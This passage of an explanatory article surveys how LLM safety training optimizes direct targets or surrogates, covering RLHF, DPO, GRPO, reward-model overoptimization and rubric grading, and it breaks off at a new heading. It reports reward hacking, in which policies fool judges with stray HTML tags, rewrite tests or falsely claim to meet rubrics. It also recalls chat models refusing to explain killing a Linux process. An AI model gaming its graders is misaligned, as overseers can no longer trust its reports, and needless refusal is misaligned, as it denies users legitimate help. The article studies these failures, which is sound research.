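# When directly optimizing a safety goal beats optimizing a surrogate, and when it backfires

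## What counts as a direct target and what counts as a surrogate

A large language model gets most of its abilities from learning to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Developers then train it for safety, so that it refuses harmful requests, stops reproducing dangerous knowledge, or reports honestly how sure it is of an answer. Training algorithms can only raise or lower a number, so developers must first express each aim as a number. They can score the behaviour they want, or use an indirect quantity that is easier to compute and that they expect to produce the behaviour.

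A model can score well on a surrogate and still do badly on the goal that the surrogate stands in for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, calls the usual objective of next-token prediction misaligned because predicting the next token of a web page is different from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely".

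### From words to a loss

The stated goal "give no meaningful help to wrongdoing" leaves a lot open, since a nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question about a lethal dose. Developers therefore write a specification, which might list the kinds of wrongdoing they have in mind, define how much detail counts as meaningful help, and describe what the model should do instead. A grader then scores each response against the specification, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The grader can be a short program, a second language model with the specification in its prompt, or a model fitted to human judgments. Finally, a training algorithm turns the scores into a loss or a reward, called the training objective, and uses its gradient to change the model's weights.

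*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as $\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$, where $r^*(x,y)$ is the developers' true judgment of response $y$ to prompt $x$ and $\tilde r(x,y)$ is the score used in training. Nobody can observe $r^*$ directly. The reward is misspecified whenever $\tilde r$ ranks responses differently from $r^*$.

A training objective is a direct target when it scores the wanted behaviour itself, using a rule, a known answer or a grader. It is a surrogate when it scores something else, such as the probability the model assigns to a particular refusal sentence. Wang and colleagues use "surrogate" more broadly, for every evaluator that stands in for the true objective, and in that sense no direct target exists. The narrower usage is still useful because a judge model that assesses whether a response would help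 a wrongdoer is scoring the wanted behaviour, even though it may make mistakes.

### Why anyone would use a surrogate

The textbook case is a program that sorts inputs into two classes, where the goal is a low error rate. For a single example, the 0–1 loss is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Grosse's lecture notes, *Training a Classifier*, explain why gradient descent cannot lower this loss. A tiny change to the weights almost never flips a label, so the slope is zero nearly everywhere and the algorithm has no direction to move in.

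The usual replacement for the 0–1 loss is the logistic loss, or cross-entropy. The classifier outputs a probability $y$ for the positive class, and its loss on a positive example is $-\log y$. An output of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, and an output of 0.00001 gives a loss of 11.5. The 0–1 loss is the same for both mistakes, while the logistic loss has a slope that the algorithm can follow from the worse one towards the better one.

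A badly chosen surrogate can do harm. Grosse's example is squared error on a linear classifier. For a positive example with target 1, an output of 9 is on the correct side by a wide margin, yet its loss is ½(9 − 1)² = 32, while the plainly wrong output 0 has a loss of ½. Training will push that 9 strongly toward 1, which may make the classifier misclassify other examples.

Statisticians have worked out when a surrogate is safe in this setting. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, proved an inequality of the form

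$$\psi(R - R^*) \le R_\varphi - R_\varphi^*$$

Here $R$ is the classifier's error rate and $R^*$ is the lowest error rate any classifier could reach. $R_\varphi$ and $R_\varphi^*$ are the same quantities for the surrogate loss, and $\psi$ is a function that depends on the surrogate. The bound is nontrivial exactly when the surrogate is "classification-calibrated", meaning that on any input whose two classes are not equally likely, minimizing the surrogate yields the more likely label. As a calibrated surrogate loss approaches its minimum, the error rate approaches its minimum too.

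The guarantee can be loose. For the exponential loss, used by AdaBoost, their formulas give $\psi(\theta) = 1 - \sqrt{1-\theta^2}$. A classifier whose surrogate loss is within 0.02 of the minimum could still have an error rate 20 percentage points above the best possible, and reducing that excess surrogate loss a hundredfold reduces the bound on excess error only tenfold. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) shows that smooth margin-based surrogates in general have this square-root behaviour near zero.

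In classification, a theorem by Bartlett and colleagues connects surrogates to the target. The theorem does not extend to the surrogates used in safety training, so it does not connect the probability of a sample refusal with the harm a chatbot does. Researchers mostly have to run experiments to find out whether a given surrogate works in safety training.

Developers use them anyway, for reasons that partly resemble those for training a classifier on a smooth loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that the score of a generated response is not a differentiable function of the model's weights, because text consists of discrete tokens. Reinforcement learning gets around this by sampling responses, scoring them, and making the better ones more probable. Grosse notes that it can lower even the 0–1 loss directly, but far less efficiently than gradient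 descent lowers a smooth loss.

Judging also takes a lot of work. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) sampled 64 answers to each question when training a model on mathematics. One pass through its roughly 144,000 questions would produce about 9.2 million answers to grade, far too many for people to read. Sometimes the model also rarely shows the wanted behaviour at the start, so a direct score has little to reward.

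### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses. It uses the same loss as pretraining, the negative log-probability of each token, but developers compute it only on the response, not the prompt. SFT does not score the responses the model itself writes. If the examples are refusals, SFT raises the probability of those refusals token by token, but does not reward an equally safe answer that is worded differently.

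A reward model is a learned grader. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard way to build one. Developers modify a language model to output a single number, then train it on pairs of responses in which a judge has marked one as better. Under the Bradley–Terry model of preference, the probability that the judge prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $r(x,y)$ is the score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the chosen response scores one point higher, and 95% when it scores three points higher. Training maximizes the log-probability of the judgments in the data.

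Reinforcement learning then trains the policy, which is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The usual objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term is the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that the trained policy produces. It measures, in nats, how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, normally the model before this stage of training. If the reference refuses a certain prompt 1% of the time and the trained policy always refuses it, with the same mix of wordings, the divergence on that prompt is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much each nat lowers the objective. Rafailov and colleagues include this penalty because the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and because the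 policy can otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

Two rewards provably lead to the same best policy if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. A proxy gap is therefore harmless, however large, if it is the same for every response to a prompt. A gap that varies between responses causes damage because the policy can raise its score by moving towards responses that the grader overrates.

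*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), one way to carry out the reinforcement step. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and the grader scores them. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight responses pass with a score of 1 and six fail with 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the passes get about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the passing responses and lowers it for those in the failing ones. A cap limits how much each update can gain from changing a token's probability, and the loss includes a KL penalty. If all eight responses score the same, every advantage is zero and the scores contribute nothing to the update.

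Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the KL-penalized objective has a known solution, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula yields a loss on the policy itself:

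$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

The "direct" in the name means only that developers can train a policy on preference pairs without a reward model in between, not that the loss is close to the goal. The loss depends only on the margin between the changes in log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses. If training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and that of the rejected response by 5, the margin grows by 3. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss then falls from 0.69 to 0.55, even though the chosen response has become about seven times less likely. Lambert reports that both probabilities often fall in practice. The lost probability has to go to responses outside the pair, possibly ones that nobody has judged, though Lambert adds that the practical effect is not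 well understood. The same book calls such losses "less direct" than SFT.

DPO has the same optimal solution as the reward-and-KL objective if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. But a finite set of preference pairs determines the implied reward only on the responses it contains.

If the goal is to give no meaningful help to wrongdoing, SFT on sample refusals and DPO on pairs of a refusal and a compliant answer both optimize surrogates. GRPO can optimize a direct target or a surrogate, depending on how responses are scored. The target is direct if a judge model checks sampled responses for meaningful help, but it is a surrogate if the score comes from a reward model fitted to general preferences, because the people who compared the responses may have been choosing the clearer or friendlier text.

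### Where the objective and the goal come apart

An objective can differ from the goal before training starts because of how it is specified. If a specification forbids help with violence but doesn't cover harmless requests, a model that refuses everything fully satisfies it. In *Over Optimization*, Lambert recalls chat models from 2023 that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, saying that harming processes is unethical. Lambert points to the guidelines for the training data, which set the balance between safety and other abilities, and to the instructions the models received in deployment, rather than to reinforcement learning itself.

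The grader may also err, passing a response that the specification rules out or failing one that it allows. Wang and colleagues sort the errors that training exploits by where they occur. Some come from surface features, such as length or a deferential tone, that correlate with high scores. Others arise because a checker evaluates only the final answer, so invented reasoning earns as much reward as sound reasoning. A policy can also exploit the known biases of a judge model, and a policy with access to tools can rewrite the tests meant to check its work. These are all forms of reward hacking, in which the policy earns reward by exploiting the grader's errors instead of by behaving as intended. Prolonged reward hacking can lead to overoptimization, where the measured score keeps rising while true quality falls. With a surrogate, the formula is the grader, and it errs whenever it gives a good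 score to a model that behaves badly.

Even a sound specification and an accurate grader apply only to the prompts in the training set. If these are all single questions in English, the objective doesn't measure how the model handles a request that a user spreads over ten messages, or one in Zulu. The model's behaviour on such requests depends on how its training happens to generalize.

The last place is the policy's own sampling. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the policy produces, so it depends on policy support, meaning whether the policy ever produces the wanted behaviour. If a suitable response turns up once in a thousand samples, a group of 64 contains at least one about 6% of the time. In the other 94% of groups, a pass/fail grader gives every sample a zero. When a success does turn up, GRPO's normalization gives it a large advantage, close to 8, so the difficulty is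 getting the first one. Developers commonly run SFT on examples first for this reason, so training on a surrogate often prepares the policy for training on a direct target.

### Two ways to be exploitable

People call a safety method "exploitable" in two senses. The first is that the policy learns during training to produce bad responses that the grader scores highly. Developers can detect this by having a more reliable judge, often a person, re-grade a sample of the responses. The second is that users can find prompts that make the finished model misbehave. To detect this, developers have to search for such prompts, because a model can have an excellent average score on ordinary prompts and still fail every time on a few unusual ones.

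Exploiting the grader and failing under attack can occur separately. A model that refuses everything has exploited a careless grader, but an attacker will get nothing out of it. A model trained with an accurate grader may still comply with a disguised request of a kind absent from its training prompts.

The theory of surrogates is also weaker for the second sense. In Zhong's adversarial setting, a classifier counts as wrong on an input if any perturbation within a small fixed radius produces a wrong label. Zhong proves that the natural convex surrogates of this worst-case error have no useful bound of the earlier kind, under mild assumptions that cover most of the classifiers people use. Some non-convex surrogates do have bounds, and a training method that Zhong based on smooth adversarial losses beat the previous best method on both robust and ordinary accuracy. These results concern small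 numerical changes to a classifier's input, whereas someone attacking a chatbot can rewrite the whole prompt.

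## How far a learned reward can be optimized before true quality falls

Overoptimization begins when a policy moves too far from the responses on which its reward model is accurate. Finding that point with human judges is expensive because it takes many labels to detect small differences in quality.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by using a model in place of human labelers. They defined true quality as the score given by a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this model to label pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these labels, and optimized a policy against a proxy while recording the gold score. The proxy gap is the difference between the proxy score and the gold score, both of which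 are known. The models belonged to the GPT-3 generation. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion.

### The rise and fall as a curve

Gao and colleagues optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the output. The model's weights don't change, and a larger n means stronger optimization. The other method was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an earlier algorithm related to GRPO. For both methods, they measured the KL divergence from the initial policy, which for best-of-n they calculated as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples therefore gives a KL divergence of 5.9 nats.

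Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) later proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. The bound is close when the policy rarely produces the same response twice. For a policy with two equally likely responses, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes.

Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gold score:

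$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Scores are shifted so that the initial policy's average is zero. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises, and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both values depend on the method and the proxy.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, reaches zero at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gold score peaks at $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, a divergence of 4 nats.

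| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, picking the best of 60,000 samples gives a worse result than picking the best of 10. A better proxy with half the $\beta$ would double the peak's height and move it out to 16 nats.

Gao and colleagues chose the parabola using data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran best-of-n up to 60,000 samples, and the parabola accurately predicted the new gold scores. The reinforcement learning curve is less well supported near its start, where its formula gives an infinite slope.

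Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for its gold score to peak and then fall. A policy can drift in ways that have nothing to do with the reward, and this drift also adds to the KL divergence. A safe number of nats for one method therefore can't be used to set a limit for the other. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

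The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and scores on single prompts are erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, and the gold score rose back to 0.55.

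Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. A high proxy score then comes partly from a better response and partly from noise, in proportion to the variances of the gold score and the noise. If the variances are equal, a response 2 points above average on the proxy is, on average, 1 point above average in gold score. The noise halves the gain, but the gold score still rises with the proxy score.

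Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and so allowed more optimization. More data also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

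### What a KL penalty changes

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score reached at a given divergence. A stronger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against divergence, as stopping training sooner would have done. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, so it widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

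*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains why the benefit of a KL penalty is limited. The penalty shrinks the set of policies that training can reach, but the policy still maximizes the same faulty proxy within that set.

The penalty did better in more recent experiments. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. Its responses beat the reference responses 44.2% of the time without a penalty and 52.8% with a tuned one. All runs in this comparison used early stopping, so the penalty provided a benefit beyond that of stopping early.

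Ackermann and colleagues also ran a gold-model experiment on summaries of Reddit posts, in which they periodically reset the KL penalty's reference to the current policy. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the resets gave better gold scores at the same divergence than any fixed penalty weight they tried, and raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. They argue that reward hacking often exploits narrow spikes in the proxy's score, and that enough training between resets moves the policy to flatter regions where the proxy is more accurate. Penalizing the size of the gradient, with no KL term, targets flatter regions more directly and raised the AlpacaFarm win rate to 59.2%. The curve of gold score against divergence therefore depends on how training moves the policy as well as on the proxy.

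### The same fall without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this prevents overoptimization. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's logistic loss on the margin with a squared error that pulls the margin towards a fixed value, and SLiC uses a loss that stops widening the margin once it is large enough. They used seven settings of the KL coefficient to produce policies at different distances from the reference, and GPT-4 judged how often each policy's summaries were better than those in the dataset.

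Win rates rose and then fell as divergence increased under all three methods. Policies with a loose KL setting mostly did best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then got worse. The decline began before they had seen any example twice, so repeated data did not cause it. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately, whereas the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The reinforcement learning curve from 2022 fitted the win rates well, but a parabola in $d$ fitted them about equally well, so these data support the humped shape more than either formula.

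Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to the fact that many different policies can fit a finite set of preference pairs equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and two contradictory labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. That is true if A and B have 50% each, but also if they have 1% each and the remaining 98% is on C, which nobody has judged. When the researchers trained a small network on a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data, while the judged responses became less likely.

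For DPO and SLiC, the reward's accuracy at ranking held-out pairs had almost no relation to the win rate, so developers could not rely on it to predict a drop in quality.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar mismatch with separate judge models. They trained policies for creative writing using online DPO, in which the current policy keeps writing new pairs for the judge to compare. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, fitted to Reddit votes, rated the results. On a fixed set of stories, judges trained to reason before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered at once. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained with reasoning judges reached a lower peak gold rating. With one reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of the recorded run.

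The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so the reasoning may not be the cause. The ranking may also be specific to the gold judge, since a different judge model chose the stories from the direct-answer side in only 42 of 80 comparisons. In the same study, loosening the KL setting raised the best gold rating, which was highest at the loosest value tested. The recorded divergence at that rating was still below 1 nat, so these runs may not have reached the point where more divergence does harm.

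### How much gain a set of comparisons can support

Developers know how much preference data they have before training starts. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but they found no clean law for how much it helped. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived such a law from a simple model of selection and then tested its shape.

In their model there is a large pool of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes some of the pool admissible as answers, each response with probability $p$. An annotator has compared $M$ pairs, and whoever chose the pairs knew neither the rewards nor the prompt to come. The base policy picks admissible responses without regard to reward, so it earns $\mu$ on average. An informed policy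 can use the comparisons in any way, but its average KL divergence from the base policy must stay within $K$ nats, the divergence budget. Aouad and colleagues prove that its expected gain over the base policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof has two steps, one for each term in the minimum. The step for $K$ uses a standard inequality: the average of a quantity $f$ under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the old one. Let $f$ be $t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the reward of the chosen response and $t$ is any positive number. Because rewards under the base policy are normal, the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

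$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. So the gain can grow no faster than the square root of the divergence, which matches the early, nearly straight part of the best-of-n curve.

The step for $M$ relies on counting responses. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and provide no information about any others, so choosing an uncompared response gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't do better than picking the best admissible response among those compared. There are on average at most $2pM$ such responses, and the expected maximum of $N$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above their mean. Including the option of no gain adds 1 to the count, so the bound is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

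Neither step depends on how developers fit the reward model or train the policy, and both hold when the labels are noisy. If $p = 1$, so that every compared response is relevant to every prompt, and the divergence budget is large enough not to matter, only the data limit applies. The ceiling is then $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 6001}$, or about 4.2σ, with 3,000 comparisons and about 5.2σ with 300,000, so a hundred times as much data raises it by less than a quarter.

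A policy can get close to the upper limit. Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset that compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which reveals their full ranking. For large budgets, a policy that uses this ranking gains about $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. Taking the square root of $M$ inside the logarithm only halves the logarithm's growth, so the upper and lower limits differ by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$.

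They advise letting the divergence budget grow like $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimization. In the example, the two limits meet at 8.7 nats for 3,000 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000. The practical difficulty is $p$, a stylized measure of how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others. At $p = 0.001$, the same two datasets would have ceilings of about 2.0σ and 3.6σ. By the formula, ten times as much data justifies roughly 2.3 more nats, but developers still have to find the starting budget by experiment.

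The bound flattens once $K$ passes the data limit, but it does not fall. In the construction that nearly reaches the bound, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each reward given the comparisons, and optimizing such an estimate harder never lowers the expected gold reward. The expected gold reward can fall only if the proxy overrates some responses, as real reward models do away from their training data. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study this more dangerous case in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable system pursuing a fixed, misspecified objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe, and that limiting its capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still yields valuable results.

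To test the predicted growth, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, enlarging the dataset by adding prompts with all their pairs. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with each proxy, and recorded the highest average gain in gold reward at any n. As a second method, they reweighted the sampled responses to approximate the best policy under a KL penalty.

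The peak gain closely followed $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, this formula explained 99.2% of the variance under best-of-n, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Across all proxy sizes and both methods, it explained 97% to 99% with clean labels and about 95% to 96% when noise had flipped a third of the labels.

This is good evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Because $a$ and $b$ are free, the fits test the shape of the curve but not the predicted constant. A plain logarithm explained 99.0% in the case just described and fit slightly better than the square root for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, though the square root fit clearly better for the two larger proxies with clean labels. Best of 8,192 corresponds to only about 8 nats, so the experiment could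 not reach either crossing point in the $p = 1$ example. It also did not train any policy, since both methods choose among responses that the original model had already written.

The theory also assumes normally distributed rewards, which the gold scores matched only roughly. This matters because extreme values can defeat a divergence budget. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are not rare enough, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence from the base policy and no real improvement. For example, the base policy might write a certain worthless response once in a million samples, and the proxy might overrate it by 10,000 points. A policy that writes it once in a thousand samples gains about 10 points of average proxy reward for less than 0.01 nats.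 The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light tails, so the problem is more of a concern for future rewards than for those models. It cannot occur with a bounded reward, such as a pass/fail score.

### Rewards that a program can check exactly

All these curves come from learned preference rewards, and true quality falls because of errors in those rewards. A target that a program can check exactly may not behave the same way.

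Ackermann and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that initially solved 37.5% of the test problems. When a rule checked the final answer against the correct one, with no KL penalty, accuracy rose to 72.9%. When a small judge model did the grading, accuracy fell to 1.9%, even though the judge's prompt included the correct answer. Policies in these experiments learned to add unnecessary brackets and HTML tags that raised the judge's score.

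A KL penalty, which holds the policy near its starting point, helped when the grader was an easily fooled judge, bringing the model back up to 55.5%. When the grader was the rule, which was not easy to fool, the penalty made almost no difference to the same model and lowered a smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast when training a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. A program can compute exactly which features of the request mattered, so the faithfulness of an explanation can be scored exactly. Training on this exact score raised faithfulness on unseen access rules from 0.731 to 0.871, averaged over two runs. Training on a looser score, which did not penalize irrelevant features, taught the model to cite far too many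 features. The looser score reached 0.940 while true faithfulness fell to 0.667.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models the pass rate on held-out data in larger training runs as an S-shaped function of the logarithm of compute, which levels off without falling. This curve can't be compared directly with the overoptimization curves because they use a different horizontal axis.

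Many rubrics and automatic checkers contain errors, and even a correct rule can miss part of the goal. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on harder mathematics with a rule-based reward and no regularization, accuracy on the hardest fifth of difficulty levels rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Accuracy on the easiest problems kept rising slightly, from 87.0% to 87.9%.

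## Written rubrics and automatic checkers as training targets

A rule that compares an answer with a known solution gives a policy little to exploit, but few safety goals have a known solution. For example, there is no answer key for whether a reply to a worried patient is accurate, careful and clear. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, and have a language model check every response against it. A rubric is a direct target because its criteria describe the behaviour developers want. Developers can also read and correct it, whereas a learned reward model's standards are hidden in its weights.

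Spelling out the goal makes it easier to see what went wrong, but it does not stop policies from exploiting the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) distinguishes failures where the grader misapplies the rubric from failures where the rubric leaves out something that matters.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. The grader sets $g_k = 1$ if it judges that the criterion describes the response, and 0 otherwise. The reward is

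$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose a user asks about a painkiller. The rubric gives 5 points for stating the maximum daily dose, 3 for advising the user to see a doctor if the pain persists, and −2 for recommending more than the maximum. A response that states the dose correctly but doesn't mention a doctor earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If the grader wrongly credits it with the missing advice, the reward rises to 1. If the response also invents a drug interaction, the reward stays the same, because no criterion covers interactions.

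Mahmoud and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. The formula allows penalties, but every weight in their data was positive.

They ran the training in each domain with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They chose these graders by comparing candidates' judgments with the majority vote of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The strong grader agreed with this panel on 92% of criteria in both domains. The weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and it wrongly passed criteria more often than it wrongly failed them. In science, 19.8% of its judgments were wrong passes and 4.4% were wrong fails.

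*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) points out that a grader can slow learning if it withholds deserved credit, and can reinforce responses that fail the rubric if it gives them credit anyway.

### When the grader misapplies the rubric

The panel played no part in training. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria that the training grader had started to credit since the last check were rejected by all three panel models.

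With the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained on the medical prompts with the weak grader, the share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

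HealthBench, an outside test that scores answers to medical conversations against rubrics written by physicians, showed the same contrast. The policy trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong grader, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. Training with the weak grader therefore improved the policy overall, but stopping at step 200 would have given a higher score.

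The panel is an imperfect reference. On a separate set of responses that human experts had marked, the panel models and the strong grader scored 79 to 81 on a measure of accuracy that weights passes and failures equally. The weak grader scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Some of the credit that the panel rejected in the strong grader's runs may therefore reflect ordinary disagreement between comparable judges, but that would not explain why the rejected share climbed so steeply with the weak grader.

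Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence with the newer Qwen3 models. They also trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and evaluated the results with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On difficult HealthBench prompts, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while the training grader's score kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

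Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort about 53,000 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the grader gave credit for content that the response had implied or left out, and in 29%, it accepted something related to the requirement but different. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but their errors were split among these causes in nearly the same proportions, so these seem to be general difficulties in applying rubrics.

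In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy trained on rubrics increasingly claimed to satisfy them even when its responses lacked the derivation or explanation the prompt asked for, and the judge could still score these responses highly. By step 600, all eight responses to a prompt received full marks in 41% of groups. The rubric scores in those groups provided no training signal, because GRPO learns from score differences within a group.

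The effective training objective is thus the rubric together with its grader. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that changing the judge while keeping the rubric fixed meaningfully changed the trained policy. To address this, it uses a group of judges as the reward and makes their disagreement part of the training signal.

### When the rubric leaves something out

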